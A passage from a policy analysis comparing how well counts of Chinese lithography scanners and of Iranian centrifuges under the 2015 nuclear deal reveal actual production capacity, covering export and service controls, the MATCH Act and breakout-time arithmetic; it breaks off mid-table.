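Most of those accelerators used dies that TSMC had made and Huawei had imported before US sanctions took effect. If "most" means more than half, fewer than 400,000 accelerators contained Chinese-made dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator at the time, has two logic dies, so SMIC would have contributed fewer than 800,000 working dies. An inspector who inferred SMIC's output from Huawei's sales would have overestimated it by at least a factor of two.

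Huawei has a reported target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres say the existing fleet "will almost certainly be capable" of printing them as the TSMC stock runs out and new fabs open. They also put China's present output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. These claims are compatible because the first is about what the scanners could print and the second is about what China makes now, but either alone would give a very different picture of Chinese chipmaking.

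The CTS report instead estimates how many accelerators a single machine could support. According to Lianhe Zaobao and a Taiwanese account, udn's *美智庫指陸加速囤積光刻機 籲全面禁售浸潤式DUV設備*, Brown and Khan think one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalent chips a year if the fab has enough other equipment. Both newspapers relay the same report, and neither explains how Brown and Khan reached the number, so it is provisional.

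Brown and Khan's figure is at least plausible as a working rate. A scanner that runs for three-quarters of the year at half its rated 275 wafers an hour makes about 900,000 passes. At 116 passes a wafer, it finishes about 7,800 wafers, which hold just under 500,000 dies. If 40 percent of the dies work, that leaves about 200,000, enough for 100,000 two-die accelerators. Brown and Khan may have used quite different assumptions, but these ordinary ones lead to the same result.

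At that rate, eight scanners could print all 1.6 million dies in Huawei's target. The estimate assumes a fab with enough etching, deposition and inspection tools, and nobody has shown that Chinese fabs have enough of them to run all 270 scanners on 7 nm chips at once. The fleet's output therefore can't be calculated by multiplying 100,000 by 270.

### Where the rest of the capacity goes

With 270 scanners at 275 wafers an hour and 116 passes per wafer, the theoretical maximum is 359 million dies. Under the assumptions just used, downtime and slow running reduce this to 135 million, and a 40 percent yield reduces it further to 54 million. Huawei's target is 1.6 million, about 3 percent of that 54 million.

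The yield figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, which cites industry insiders as putting yields at about 40 percent with older scanners, compared with the usual 80. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5 nm process. Even at 20 percent, Huawei's target would take only about 6 percent of the fleet's working capacity, or 16 scanners. Poor yields raise the cost of each chip considerably, but they cannot explain most of the gap.

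Memory accounts for a good deal of it. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* gives a projection of about 350,000 wafer starts a month for CXMT by the end of 2026, or 4.2 million a year. CXMT has no EUV scanners, so its newer memory also depends on repeated immersion exposures. If each wafer needed 20 immersion passes (an illustrative figure), CXMT would occupy about 93 scanners at the working rate above. YMTC would need additional scanners.

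Not all of this memory can be counted as civilian, because the NXT:1980i can also make HBM2 and HBM2e, two older generations of high-bandwidth memory, as Brown and Khan note. A scanner in a memory fab may therefore be helping to make AI accelerators. A scanner working on 7 nm logic may instead be printing phone processors, since SMIC has used its 7 nm process for Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip.

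Older logic chips take another large share. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and an immersion scanner can print features of that class in a single exposure. The memory makers' stockpiles suggest that some machines are in storage. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and packaging may also keep Huawei from using more logic dies than planned, much as they limit TSMC's customers.

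No public source shows how many scanners serve each of these uses. That breakdown would be the most useful fact for an agreement on AI chips, and it could change without any scanner moving. If China assigned 16 scanners to Huawei's dies instead of eight, and had the other equipment and inputs to match, it could double its output of those dies while the inventory stayed at 343.

A tool count is therefore close to useless for verifying a low limit. If an agreement allowed China 1.6 million AI dies a year, a single scanner could exceed the limit, because it could print about 5.4 million on the most generous assumptions in the table. Inspectors could confirm compliance from the count alone only if China gave up all of its immersion scanners, including those that make chips for cars and phones.

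The count matters more if the concern is whether China could match its rivals. If 1.6 million dies were 2 percent of the US-led industry's output, matching that output would take 80 million dies. At 200,000 working dies per scanner, China would need about 400 scanners, more than it has imported since 2012. The comparison is loose because the 2 percent figure describes capacity in general and the dies differ in quality. Still, it may explain why Washington worries about additional scanners even though China already has far more than Huawei now needs.

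### Controls on end use and controls on capability

Export officials face the same ambiguity as inspectors, but they have to decide whether to license a scanner before anyone has printed a wafer with it. Governments have tried to get around this by asking the buyer what the machine is for or by looking at what it can do.

US rules have tended to depend on who is buying a scanner and for what purpose. US export controls generally exempt foreign goods with only a small share of US parts. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed this "de minimis" exemption for certain scanners, including the NXT:1980Di, according to South China Morning Post's *How latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link*. The new rule seemed to cover the NXT:1980Di everywhere in China, but Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* reported that ASML, after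 talks with US officials, said it applied to "a limited number of advanced production facilities". Fabs that made older chips could still buy the machine.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* criticizes this arrangement because it bars only particular Chinese companies from buying immersion scanners, leaving others free to order them. The Dutch government has required a license to export the NXT:1980i since September 2024, but decides case by case. Brown and Khan complain that it has approved many exports without publishing its criteria for judging Chinese fabs.

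A control on a scanner's declared use fails if that use changes, and Brown and Khan describe several ways it could. A fab could upgrade an older production line, or it could send the scanner or its key parts to a restricted fab. Two fabs could also share the work by passing half-finished wafers between them.

Sharing wafers would be especially hard for inspectors to detect. In the 116-pass recipe above, 48 passes print the 12 critical layers and 68 print everything else. An unrestricted fab could take over those 68 passes, more than half of the scanner work, and its scanners would appear to be doing ordinary work on coarse patterns. The restricted fab could then use its own scanners only for the critical layers and finish more than twice as many wafers as before. To detect this, inspectors would have to follow the wafers between the two sites or compare the masks used at both.

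Fedasiuk and Torres would rather control scanners by their technical performance. They propose thresholds based on the wavelength of the light, the aperture of the lens, the use of immersion and the overlay, which is the accuracy with which one exposure lines up with another. The thresholds would have to rely largely on overlay to distinguish between immersion scanners, since all of them use the same wavelength. Overlay is also directly relevant because repeated exposures are useless if they don't line up. The NXT:1980i achieves an overlay of 2.5 nm between different machines, and the newer NXT:2100i achieves 1.3 nm.

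Officials can check compliance with such a rule before the machine ships, without having to prove what the buyer intends. In the output formula, the rule limits S, the number of scanners, whereas a rule on declared use tries to limit a, the share of passes that goes to AI chips. But it also restricts buyers who really do make chips for cars. ASML markets the machine for both advanced and mature nodes on its product page, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. Any threshold strict enough to keep the NXT:1980Fi from SMIC's 7 nm lines would keep it from 28 nm lines too.

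A scanner's capability can also change after it is sold. The Commerce Department in effect acknowledged this in December 2024, when it restricted software that can reconfigure older scanners for repeated exposure. Fedasiuk and Torres add that Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own tools for making 7 nm chips on ASML's older equipment. Buyers could also import components separately and assemble a scanner in China. Fedasiuk and Torres consider this a real risk, but argue that assembling a scanner is far harder than buying a complete one and that governments can extend the controls to vital parts.

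As evidence that buyers divert exported tools, they mention that SMIC has tested 7 nm production on a scanner designed for 28 nm chips. But the article they cite is about China's first homegrown immersion scanner, which no Western export rule could have stopped, so the example is weaker evidence of diversion than it seems. It does support their broader point that a label such as "28 nm tool" is a poor guide to what a fab can make with it.

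### Cutting off service to turn installed scanners into idle ones

Neither kind of export control affects the scanners already in China. If eight to 16 scanners are enough for Huawei's target, China could multiply its output of AI dies by reassigning machines, even under a complete ban on new sales, as long as its supporting equipment kept up. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* understates what China could do with its existing scanners when it argues that, without good domestic machines, the country can expand 7 nm production only through imports.

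Fedasiuk and Torres therefore want to restrict maintenance as well. Immersion scanners need specialized service about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site. IO+ reports that without ASML's help, yields in Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. A service ban is meant to lower operating capacity without changing installed capacity, so inspectors would count the same machines before and after it, even if half the scanners had stopped.

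A lack of parts and expertise could reduce AI chip production much less than it reduces the number of working scanners. If two-thirds of the 270 scanners went out of action, the remaining 90 would still be several times as many as Huawei's target requires. A government that gave priority to AI could keep the scanners making AI chips running with parts from other fabs, and makers of memory and car chips would suffer first. But spare machines are little help if the same component wears out in every scanner at about the same time, and a fab that lacks ASML's software and calibration may have working parts but poor overlay.

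@lithos_graphein objects that a service ban would give China the technology it needs to replace ASML. The author argues that ASML's withdrawal would leave the fleet to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese scanner maker, which could take the machines apart and study them. The author considers the data that the scanners generate even more valuable. The fabs cannot see this data, which ASML uses to improve its designs. The author thinks that exporting some immersion scanners and continuing to service them would keep Chinese competitors out of the market indefinitely.

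It is hard to judge how much of this is right. The author is anonymous, and the claim that exports can block Chinese competitors forever is a strong one, given that a Chinese firm is already preparing to deliver its first machines. The point about data is more convincing, and it also matters for verification, because a company that maintains scanners learns which of them are running, how hard their owners use them and when they break down. ASML's service records may be the best evidence of China's operating capacity available outside the fabs. If ASML's engineers leave, they will stop collecting that evidence, and outsiders won't know the condition of the scanners when a later agreement begins.

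### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress combines limits on sales with limits on service. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026, as H.R. 8170 in the House and S. 4281 in the Senate. Under the bill, the United States would first press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would itself restrict their companies' exports.

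The House and Senate gave allies different deadlines. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 150-day limit in the Senate bill, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. The House version allows 240 days from the start, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* (amuse on X), an opinion piece by an opponent of the Act. The Senate's version for the annual defense bill covers every immersion scanner, so in effect it stops machines at the border based on their capability. It also singles out fabs with ties to SMIC, Huawei and the large memory makers, and in effect lets the machines already installed there decay.

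In early December 2026 the Act was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the defense bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. During the negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted scanners with a requirement for US permission. The effect depends on how officials treat the applications. The earlier Senate text also required licenses for repairs and software updates, but it set a policy of denying them, which would have been almost the same as a ban.

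A license requirement could help with verification. Officials could allow ASML to service a scanner only if the fab let ASML report how many passes the machine had made, or what kind of wafers it was printing. Nothing in the published accounts of the Act suggests that its sponsors intend this, and Chinese fabs might well prefer to go without the service.

The Dutch government has led the opposition, and the European Commission has joined it. Dutch ministers object mainly to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may sell. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, and its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce its revenue by 14 to 15 percent. The Hindustan Times article argues that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead.

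The article also discusses the harm to ordinary chip buyers from a control on new immersion scanners. China could not expand 28 nm production without them, and supplies of older memory chips would tighten when prices are already high. Because the control cannot separate one use from another, its supporters have to accept a shortage of car chips to prevent a possible increase in AI chips. The size of that increase depends on how China allocates its scanners, which they cannot see.

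Critics doubt that the Act would slow China's AI chipmaking much. David Dai, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink circuits any further with their present tools. In *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, Stokel-Walker (2026) cites experts who consider progress beyond the 5 nm class uneconomic. Bernstein also estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied more than 25 percent of the chipmaking equipment sold in the country in 2026, up from less than 10 percent five years earlier. The critics expect a ban to speed up this shift to domestic tools.

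Fedasiuk and Torres can reply that gradual controls have already failed once. Chinese firms had about two years between the first talk of Dutch restrictions and their extension to the NXT:1980i, and they used the time to buy scanners in large numbers. This is a good argument against announcing a limit long before it takes effect. It also applies to the MATCH Act, which would give allies up to eight months before the restrictions begin.

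## Natanz and Fordow under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

In 2015, the world knew how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how many were enriching uranium, because IAEA inspectors visited the plants and reported both numbers. The world does not have both numbers for China's scanners.

Iran had two enrichment sites. Natanz held the main Fuel Enrichment Plant and a small pilot plant for testing new centrifuges. Iran built Fordow inside a mountain and disclosed it only after foreign intelligence services had found it. Nearly all the centrifuges were IR-1s, a first-generation model based on an old Dutch design that Iran had acquired from Pakistan.

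In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lewis's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal* gives the centrifuge counts from May 2015.

| Site | Installed, May 2015 | Enriching, May 2015 | Installed under the deal | Allowed to enrich under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | 16,428 | 9,156 | 5,060 | 5,060 |
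| Fordow | 2,710 | 696 | 1,044 | 0 |
| Total | 19,138 | 9,852 | 6,104 | 5,060 |

Lewis gives a total of 19,113 installed machines, 25 fewer than the sum of his figures for each site. *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, rounds the totals to about 19,500 installed and 9,900 enriching. It lists 3,000 machines at Fordow, which is closer to the site's capacity than to the number installed there.

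On either set of figures, the deal removed about two-thirds of the installed centrifuges and nearly half of those enriching uranium. The guide's uranium chapter, *3. Uranium*, gets the first fraction right but says that Iran had to remove "about one-third of its operating centrifuges". The cut from 9,900 to 5,060 was 49 percent. The mistake may come from counting all 6,104 remaining machines as operating, which would make the cut 38 percent, but the deal did not allow the 1,044 at Fordow to enrich uranium. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, makes a bigger error of the same kind when it describes a reduction in "operating" IR-1s from nearly 20,000, half of which were not enriching uranium.

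The installed and operating counts also changed separately as Iran carried out the deal. In the first four weeks, workers removed 4,112 IR-1s and 160 of the more advanced IR-2m machines from the main hall at Natanz, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. They removed another 258 centrifuges from Fordow. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* adds that none of the removed machines had been enriching uranium, so Iran had given up almost a quarter of its installed centrifuges without losing any current output.

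The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Natanz had no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges installed on January 16, 2016. According to a footnote, the main plant was not enriching that day, so its operating capacity was zero while the limit on installed machines was in force.

### What Annex I limited

The detailed rules are in the European External Action Service's *Annex I*, the part of the deal that covers nuclear measures. For ten years, paragraph 27 allows Iran no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in no more than 30 cascades "in their current configurations", in the units of the main plant that were then operating.

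The main text of the agreement, in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), sets 5,060 centrifuges as the limit on "total installed" capacity, so an idle centrifuge at Natanz counts toward the limit. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that analyzes Iran's program, had warned in *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran* against a weaker rule that would have let Iran leave its excess machines in the halls as long as they did not enrich.

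Inspectors can check the number of cascades against the number of machines. Lewis lists 14 cascades of 164 machines and 16 of 174, for a total of 5,080. Swapping 164 and 174 gives exactly 5,060, the deal's limit for Natanz, so he probably reversed them.

The words about configuration matter because the same machines can enrich uranium to different levels depending on how pipes connect them. Before an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran had connected cascades so that the output of one fed into the next, to reach nearly 20 percent uranium-235. *Necessary Safeguards for a Final Deal with Iran*, from JINSA, a Washington think tank critical of the negotiations, argued that inspectors would have to verify that these connecting pipes were still absent. Counting centrifuges alone would not show whether the pipes were there.

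Paragraph 29 required Iran to move the excess machines to Hall B of the main plant, under continuous IAEA monitoring, along with their cascades' UF6 pipework, valves, pressure sensors and frequency inverters (the electronics that drive the motors). Iran was allowed to take an IR-1 out of storage only to replace a failed or damaged IR-1, one for one, and the IAEA had to confirm the failure or damage before Iran removed the broken machine. Without that check, Iran could have swapped weak but working machines for better ones, raising its output while the count stayed at 5,060.

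Two other paragraphs of the deal limit where centrifuges may be. For 15 years Iran may install them only at named locations, and it may enrich uranium only at Natanz. This makes a hidden plant much simpler to judge than a hidden use of a known plant, because inspectors who found a cascade outside the named locations would not have to show what it was for.

### How hard each cascade would be to restart

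Annex I puts centrifuges out of use in several ways but does not specify how long Iran would need to reverse each one. The order below, from quickest to slowest, is therefore based on the work needed to return a single cascade to operation.

| State of the cascade | Where the deal used it | Work needed to enrich uranium again |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning without uranium | Two cascades at Fordow, for a time | Bring in UF6 and feed it |
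| Installed but not spinning | Two cascades at Fordow, later four | Run the machines up to speed, then feed them |
| Adapted for other isotopes | Two cascades at Fordow | Bring back the UF6 pipework and reconnect the feed line |
| Dismantled and stored | About 13,000 machines in Hall B | Install, balance, pipe and wire every machine |
| Rotors removed, pipes filled with resin | One cascade in the pilot plant | Replace the pipework, refit the rotors, rebuild power, vacuum and cooling |

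The table's last row covers paragraph 41. Iran removed the rotors, injected epoxy resin into the feed, product and waste pipes, and took out the controls and electrical systems. The IAEA verified this work in January 2016. The resin hardens inside the pipes, so a technician can't undo the damage by opening a valve, and an inspector can check for it without relying on a seal.

The negotiators required such a drastic method for only one centrifuge cascade. They were stricter with the unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium. Iran had to remove the reactor's calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel channels, and fill its openings with concrete.

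The order changes for the whole fleet because the number of machines matters as much as their condition. Iran might rebuild the resin-filled cascade sooner than it could reinstall 13,000 stored centrifuges. The machines at Fordow were the closest to being usable. Before the deal, the Institute for Science and International Security had proposed disabling excess machines so that a restart would take at least a month, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two cascades still spinning at Fordow, with nearly all of their pipework in place, would hardly have met that standard.

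At Fordow, Iran first removed the excess centrifuges and their UF6 pipework, then had up to another year to remove cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and the blocks on which the machines had stood. Amano (2017) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal* that Iran had finished the removal within the deadline.

### Fordow and stable isotopes

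Paragraph 46 allowed Iran to keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow, in six cascades of 174. With Russia's help, Iran was to convert two cascades that had never held UF6 so that they could separate stable isotopes, the non-radioactive forms of an element, for medical and industrial use. The other four would supply spare machines and otherwise stand idle, except that two of them would spin until the conversion was complete.

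A centrifuge can also separate isotopes in gases other than UF6. At Fordow it therefore became a dual-use machine, like a lithography scanner, and the number of machines no longer showed what the site was producing. Annex I added rules that did not depend on the count. It barred Iran from keeping nuclear material at Fordow for 15 years and let inspectors visit every day. The IAEA also had to establish a baseline for the uranium left over from earlier enrichment, so that inspectors could tell whether any traces they found were new.

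Inspectors at Fordow could look for uranium and treat its presence as a violation, because enrichment requires it and making stable isotopes does not. Inspectors could not use materials in the same way to tell whether a scanner is making phone chips or AI chips, because both require silicon wafers and photoresist.

The conversion began slowly. In September 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had taken two centrifuges out of the six cascades, modified them and set them up separately for initial isotope research. The other 1,042 remained in place. Converting a plant can leave most of its machines unchanged, and still available for their old purpose, for a long time.

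### Why the type of centrifuge matters

The deal specifies the model as well as the number of centrifuges, 5,060 IR-1s, because later models do several times as much work. The ratings in the table come from *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2016) and are for machines running in full cascades, where output is about 80 percent of the theoretical value. The capacities in the last column are this report's own calculations.

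| Type | SWU a year per machine | Capacity of 5,060 machines, SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.9–1.0 | 4,554–5,060 |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | 18,700 |
| IR-4 | 3.8 | 19,200 |
| IR-6 | 6.5 (estimate) | 32,900 |
| IR-8 | 13 (estimate) | 65,800 |

The IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium, so its rating was a projection. Even without the IR-8, Iran could have quadrupled its capacity by changing models if the deal had limited only the number of centrifuges.

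In *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, and Simon Henderson proposed that the deal limit capacity directly, with a ceiling of 5,000 SWU a year for all installed machines. The final text still limits the number of centrifuges but moves some way towards their position. Paragraph 55 requires an agreed procedure for measuring how well the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4 perform, and *3. Uranium* explains that a significantly improved IR-1 would put Iran over the limit even at 5,060 machines.

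Under Iran's long-term enrichment plan, which the parties did not publish but the Associated Press obtained, Iran would replace its IR-1s with IR-2m or IR-4 machines from year 11. The number allowed would depend on their measured output. Iran could have 3,500 machines if each achieved 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each achieved 5 SWU or more. Between those values, the number would fall as output rose. The parties would adjust the number every eight months. Total capacity would be about 12,500 SWU a year whichever model Iran chose.

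The Institute for Science and International Security found a gap in this rule. The permitted number stays at 2,500 for machines rated above 5 SWU a year, so 2,500 machines rated at 6 would give Iran 15,000 SWU a year without breaking the limit. Iran would gain capacity by making its centrifuges spin faster. A conversion rate between machine types has to cover machines better than any the negotiators expect. Iran began to abandon the deal's limits in 2019, so it never used this gap.

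### From 5,060 centrifuges to a breakout time

The parties disagreed about the IR-1 as well. According to Heinonen and Henderson, the United States rated it at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used 0.66. They also cite Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, who said in 2014 that the machine yielded less than 2 SWU in practice. They assume he was measuring the mass of UF6, which includes the fluorine, and convert his figure to about 1.3 SWU of uranium.

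To turn capacity into time, one needs the amount of separative work for a bomb. The standard formula is:

**SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)**

**V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of that uranium that are uranium-235. Both total uranium and uranium-235 have to balance, so F = P + W, and F × f = P × p + W × w. The value function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The formula therefore counts a plant's work both in enriching the product and in removing uranium-235 from the waste.

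The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb, called a significant quantity, is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Paragraph 56 of the deal limits Iran's stock to 300 kg of UF6 enriched to at most 3.67 percent. About a third of that weight is fluorine, which leaves 203 kg of uranium containing 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That is less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have to enrich natural uranium to get the rest.

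If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, enriching the stock to 90 percent yields 7.6 kg and takes 526 SWU. The remaining 20.2 kg must come from natural uranium at 193 SWU per kilogram, which takes another 3,889 SWU. The total is about 4,415 SWU. These figures and the two tables below are this report's own calculations.

| SWU a year per IR-1 | Capacity of 5,060 machines, SWU a year | Time to one significant quantity |
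|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (Iran) | 3,340 | 15.9 months |
| 0.9 (United States, low) | 4,554 | 11.6 months |
| 1.0 (United States, high) | 5,060 | 10.5 months |
| 1.3 (from Salehi's statement) | 6,578 | 8.1 months |

The American ratings give a result close to the one year that the Obama administration claimed. The calculation assumes that every machine switches to weapon-grade production at once and without losses. Iran's cascades were not arranged for that, as *3. Uranium* notes, so the real time would be somewhat longer. The last row agrees with Heinonen and Henderson's estimate of seven or eight months.

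With the number of centrifuges fixed at 5,060, the estimate still varies by a factor of two depending on the rating assumed for each IR-1. Heinonen and Henderson point out that broken machines and isolated cascade sections may have made the IR-1 look worse than it was. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* counters that Iran had little reason to hold its machines back, since it had spent years trying to build up a large uranium stock quickly. That favors a rating near 1.0 SWU, which also fits eight years of operating history. Iran's figure of 0.66 looks too low for a safety calculation, because Heinonen and Henderson cite inspection data showing that IR-1s occasionally reached 1 SWU or slightly more.

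The limits on Iran's uranium stock matter even more than the centrifuges' rating. The next table keeps all 5,060 centrifuges at 1.0 SWU a year each and changes only the uranium Iran has at the start.

| Uranium in stock | Separative work still needed | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,360 SWU | 12.7 months |
| 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67 percent | 4,415 SWU | 10.5 months |
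| 1,100 kg of UF6 at 3.67 percent | 1,917 SWU | 4.5 months |
| 190 kg of UF6 at 20 percent | 513 SWU | 1.2 months |

Almost two-thirds of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium reaches 3.67 percent, so a stock of ordinary reactor-grade material greatly shortens the time needed. Before the deal, Iran had about 7,600 kg of such UF6, several times what it needed for the third row. The last row shows what the 3.67 percent limit adds. In November 2013, Iran had 196 kg of UF6 at nearly 20 percent, roughly the amount in that row. By 2015 it had diluted this material or converted it to other forms.

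Inspectors had to check the stock repeatedly because 5,060 IR-1s at full output could produce 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67 percent in about ten weeks. Once the stock reached that limit, Iran had to sell or dilute any excess, and inspectors had to confirm each sale or dilution.

All these times end when Iran has the uranium, and turning it into a weapon would take longer. The times could be shorter if a skilled designer needed less than 25 kg, but the Brookings article considers it unlikely that a state would risk so much on a first bomb and then try to use less material.

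### Storing the excess machines or destroying them

The one-year estimate assumes that the excess centrifuges stay in storage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) called this "untested disablement", since the estimate holds only if Iran throws out the inspectors and then leaves thousands of usable machines alone for a year. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas found the assumption laughable. The Tower quotes a similar warning from David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, who thought the excess machines should ideally be destroyed because Iran could otherwise reinstall them and break out in far less than a year. JINSA also wanted them destroyed or, failing that, stored at a remote site under IAEA control. The deal stores them in Hall B, in the same plant as the machines that Iran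 may run.

The Brookings article agrees that Iran would use the stored machines but disputes how fast. Workers have to install, balance and spin each one, and centrifuges break if they hurry. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 between November 2011 and November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year. At the faster pace, putting 13,000 back would take more than two years. (That Iran removed 147 a day in 2015 says little about this, because taking a centrifuge out requires no balancing.)

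Iran could shorten its breakout time without reinstalling all the excess centrifuges. The 1,008 IR-2m machines from the main plant were 8 percent of the excess, but at 3.7 SWU each they could provide about 3,700 SWU a year, nearly three-quarters as much as all 5,060 permitted IR-1s. If Iran installed 6,000 machines a year, it could reinstall the IR-2ms in two months. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that using them would reduce the breakout time from 12 months to seven.

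If Iran reinstalled the IR-2ms first and then IR-1s at the same pace, and every machine worked from the day it was installed, the 10.5 months calculated above would shrink to about six (own arithmetic). Storage therefore made a real difference to the estimate, as the critics argued. The defenders were also right that it did not bring Iran back to the two or three months of 2015, because Iran would still have had only 300 kg of enriched uranium to start from.

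The case for letting Iran store its centrifuges depends mainly on having warning of any reinstallation. Iran would have to break seals, carry machines out of a monitored hall and reconnect pipes and inverters in rooms that inspectors could visit daily. The Brookings author writes that even the IAEA's harshest critics would admit that 13,000 extra centrifuges "would be hard to miss". This is convincing about detection, but monitoring does not slow the installation, and governments also need time to act. Heinonen and Henderson expected that establishing a violation, persuading political leaders and winning over other countries would take several months. A mass reinstallation would be harder to explain away than most violations, which might shorten that process, and governments would need it to be shorter if they had six months instead of ten.

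The Brookings article also argues that destroying the removed IR-1s instead of storing them could have made inspections harder. IR-1s break down regularly, so without a reserve Iran would have demanded the right to keep making them. Inspectors would then have had to tell legal production from production for a secret plant. Annex I avoids this by letting Iran make new IR-1s only when the stored reserve falls to 500. With about 12,000 IR-1s in storage, reaching 500 within a decade would take some 1,150 failures a year, equal to nearly a fifth of all the IR-1s left installed (own arithmetic). In practice, any new IR-1 was therefore evidence of a violation.

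This is a strong argument for keeping spare IR-1s, perhaps several thousand of them, but not for keeping the IR-2ms, which could not replace an IR-1 under the one-for-one rule and would have shortened a breakout the most. Iran wanted to keep the IR-2ms because its long-term plan was to take them out of storage in year 11 and enrich uranium with them. Iran had also said for years that it would never destroy any centrifuges, so the alternative to storage may have been no agreement. JINSA (2022) still listed the stored machines among the deal's significant concessions.

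### What supported the count

The rules on storage depend on inspectors knowing about every centrifuge. A count at Natanz and Fordow could not rule out centrifuges elsewhere, so the deal also covered parts that Iran could use to build more. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, and some models join several rotor tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Rotor tubes and bellows are difficult to make. Paragraph 80 required Iran to declare all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside existing machines, and allowed the IAEA to number and count them.

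Iran also had to declare the equipment for making these parts, namely flow-forming machines for metal tubes, filament-winding machines for fiber tubes, and the mandrels around which both are formed. The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously. If the initial inventory was complete and Iran had no other workshop, every centrifuge in the country had to contain a rotor on the IAEA's list. This check would miss rotors that Iran had made earlier and not declared.

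Inspectors had daily access to Natanz and Fordow on request. Electronic seals reported their status to inspectors, and an instrument on the pipes at Natanz continuously measured the enrichment level to confirm that it stayed at or below 3.67 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA*. A centrifuge count could not have confirmed this, because the same number of machines can enrich uranium to different levels. By June 2016 the IAEA was receiving 25 percent more images and data from its remote systems each day than before the deal.

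The deal also allowed the IAEA to follow all uranium ore concentrate to the conversion plant for 25 years, which would make it harder to supply a hidden enrichment site. The limits on centrifuges were to last ten years, and those on the enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level 15. Because the monitoring of centrifuge rotors and bellows was to last 20 years, inspectors would still have known how many centrifuges Iran could build after it was free to install more.

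The deal gave Iran at most 24 days to let the IAEA into an undeclared site after the agency requested access. Brookings' *Debating the Iran nuclear deal*, by a former American negotiator, concedes that Iran could clean up small-scale work in that time, especially if it involved no nuclear material. Supporters of the deal argued that Iran could not hide an enrichment plant or a centrifuge workshop so quickly, and that uranium would probably leave detectable traces.

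The rules on components proved harder to apply than the limit of 5,060 centrifuges. Paragraph 61 of the agreement allows Iran to make centrifuge parts only to meet the needs of its permitted program, "consistent with" its enrichment plan, but neither the agreement nor the plan defines that phrase. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that by August 2016 Iran appeared to be making, or trying to make, more components than its need for replacement centrifuges justified. Inspectors could count the rotor tubes, but the agreement set no numerical limit on them.

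## Iran from 2019 to 2026, when installed and operating centrifuges diverged

The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one, and on February 23, 2021, it stopped implementing them altogether. The deal's limit of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz had covered both installed and operating machines. By June 2025 Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges at its declared plants, most of them newer models, and thousands were idle.

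IAEA inspectors could still enter those plants and count the centrifuges in them, but they no longer knew how many Iran had made or where it kept the rest.

### Planned, installed and operating cascades

The IAEA sorted Iran's cascades into three categories in its report of May 31, 2025, the last quarterly report before Israel and the United States attacked the plants. The totals below were calculated by addition.

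| Plant | Centrifuge | Planned | Installed | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | IR-1 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| | IR-2m | 39 | 39 | 31 |
| | IR-4 | 30 | 23 | 12 |
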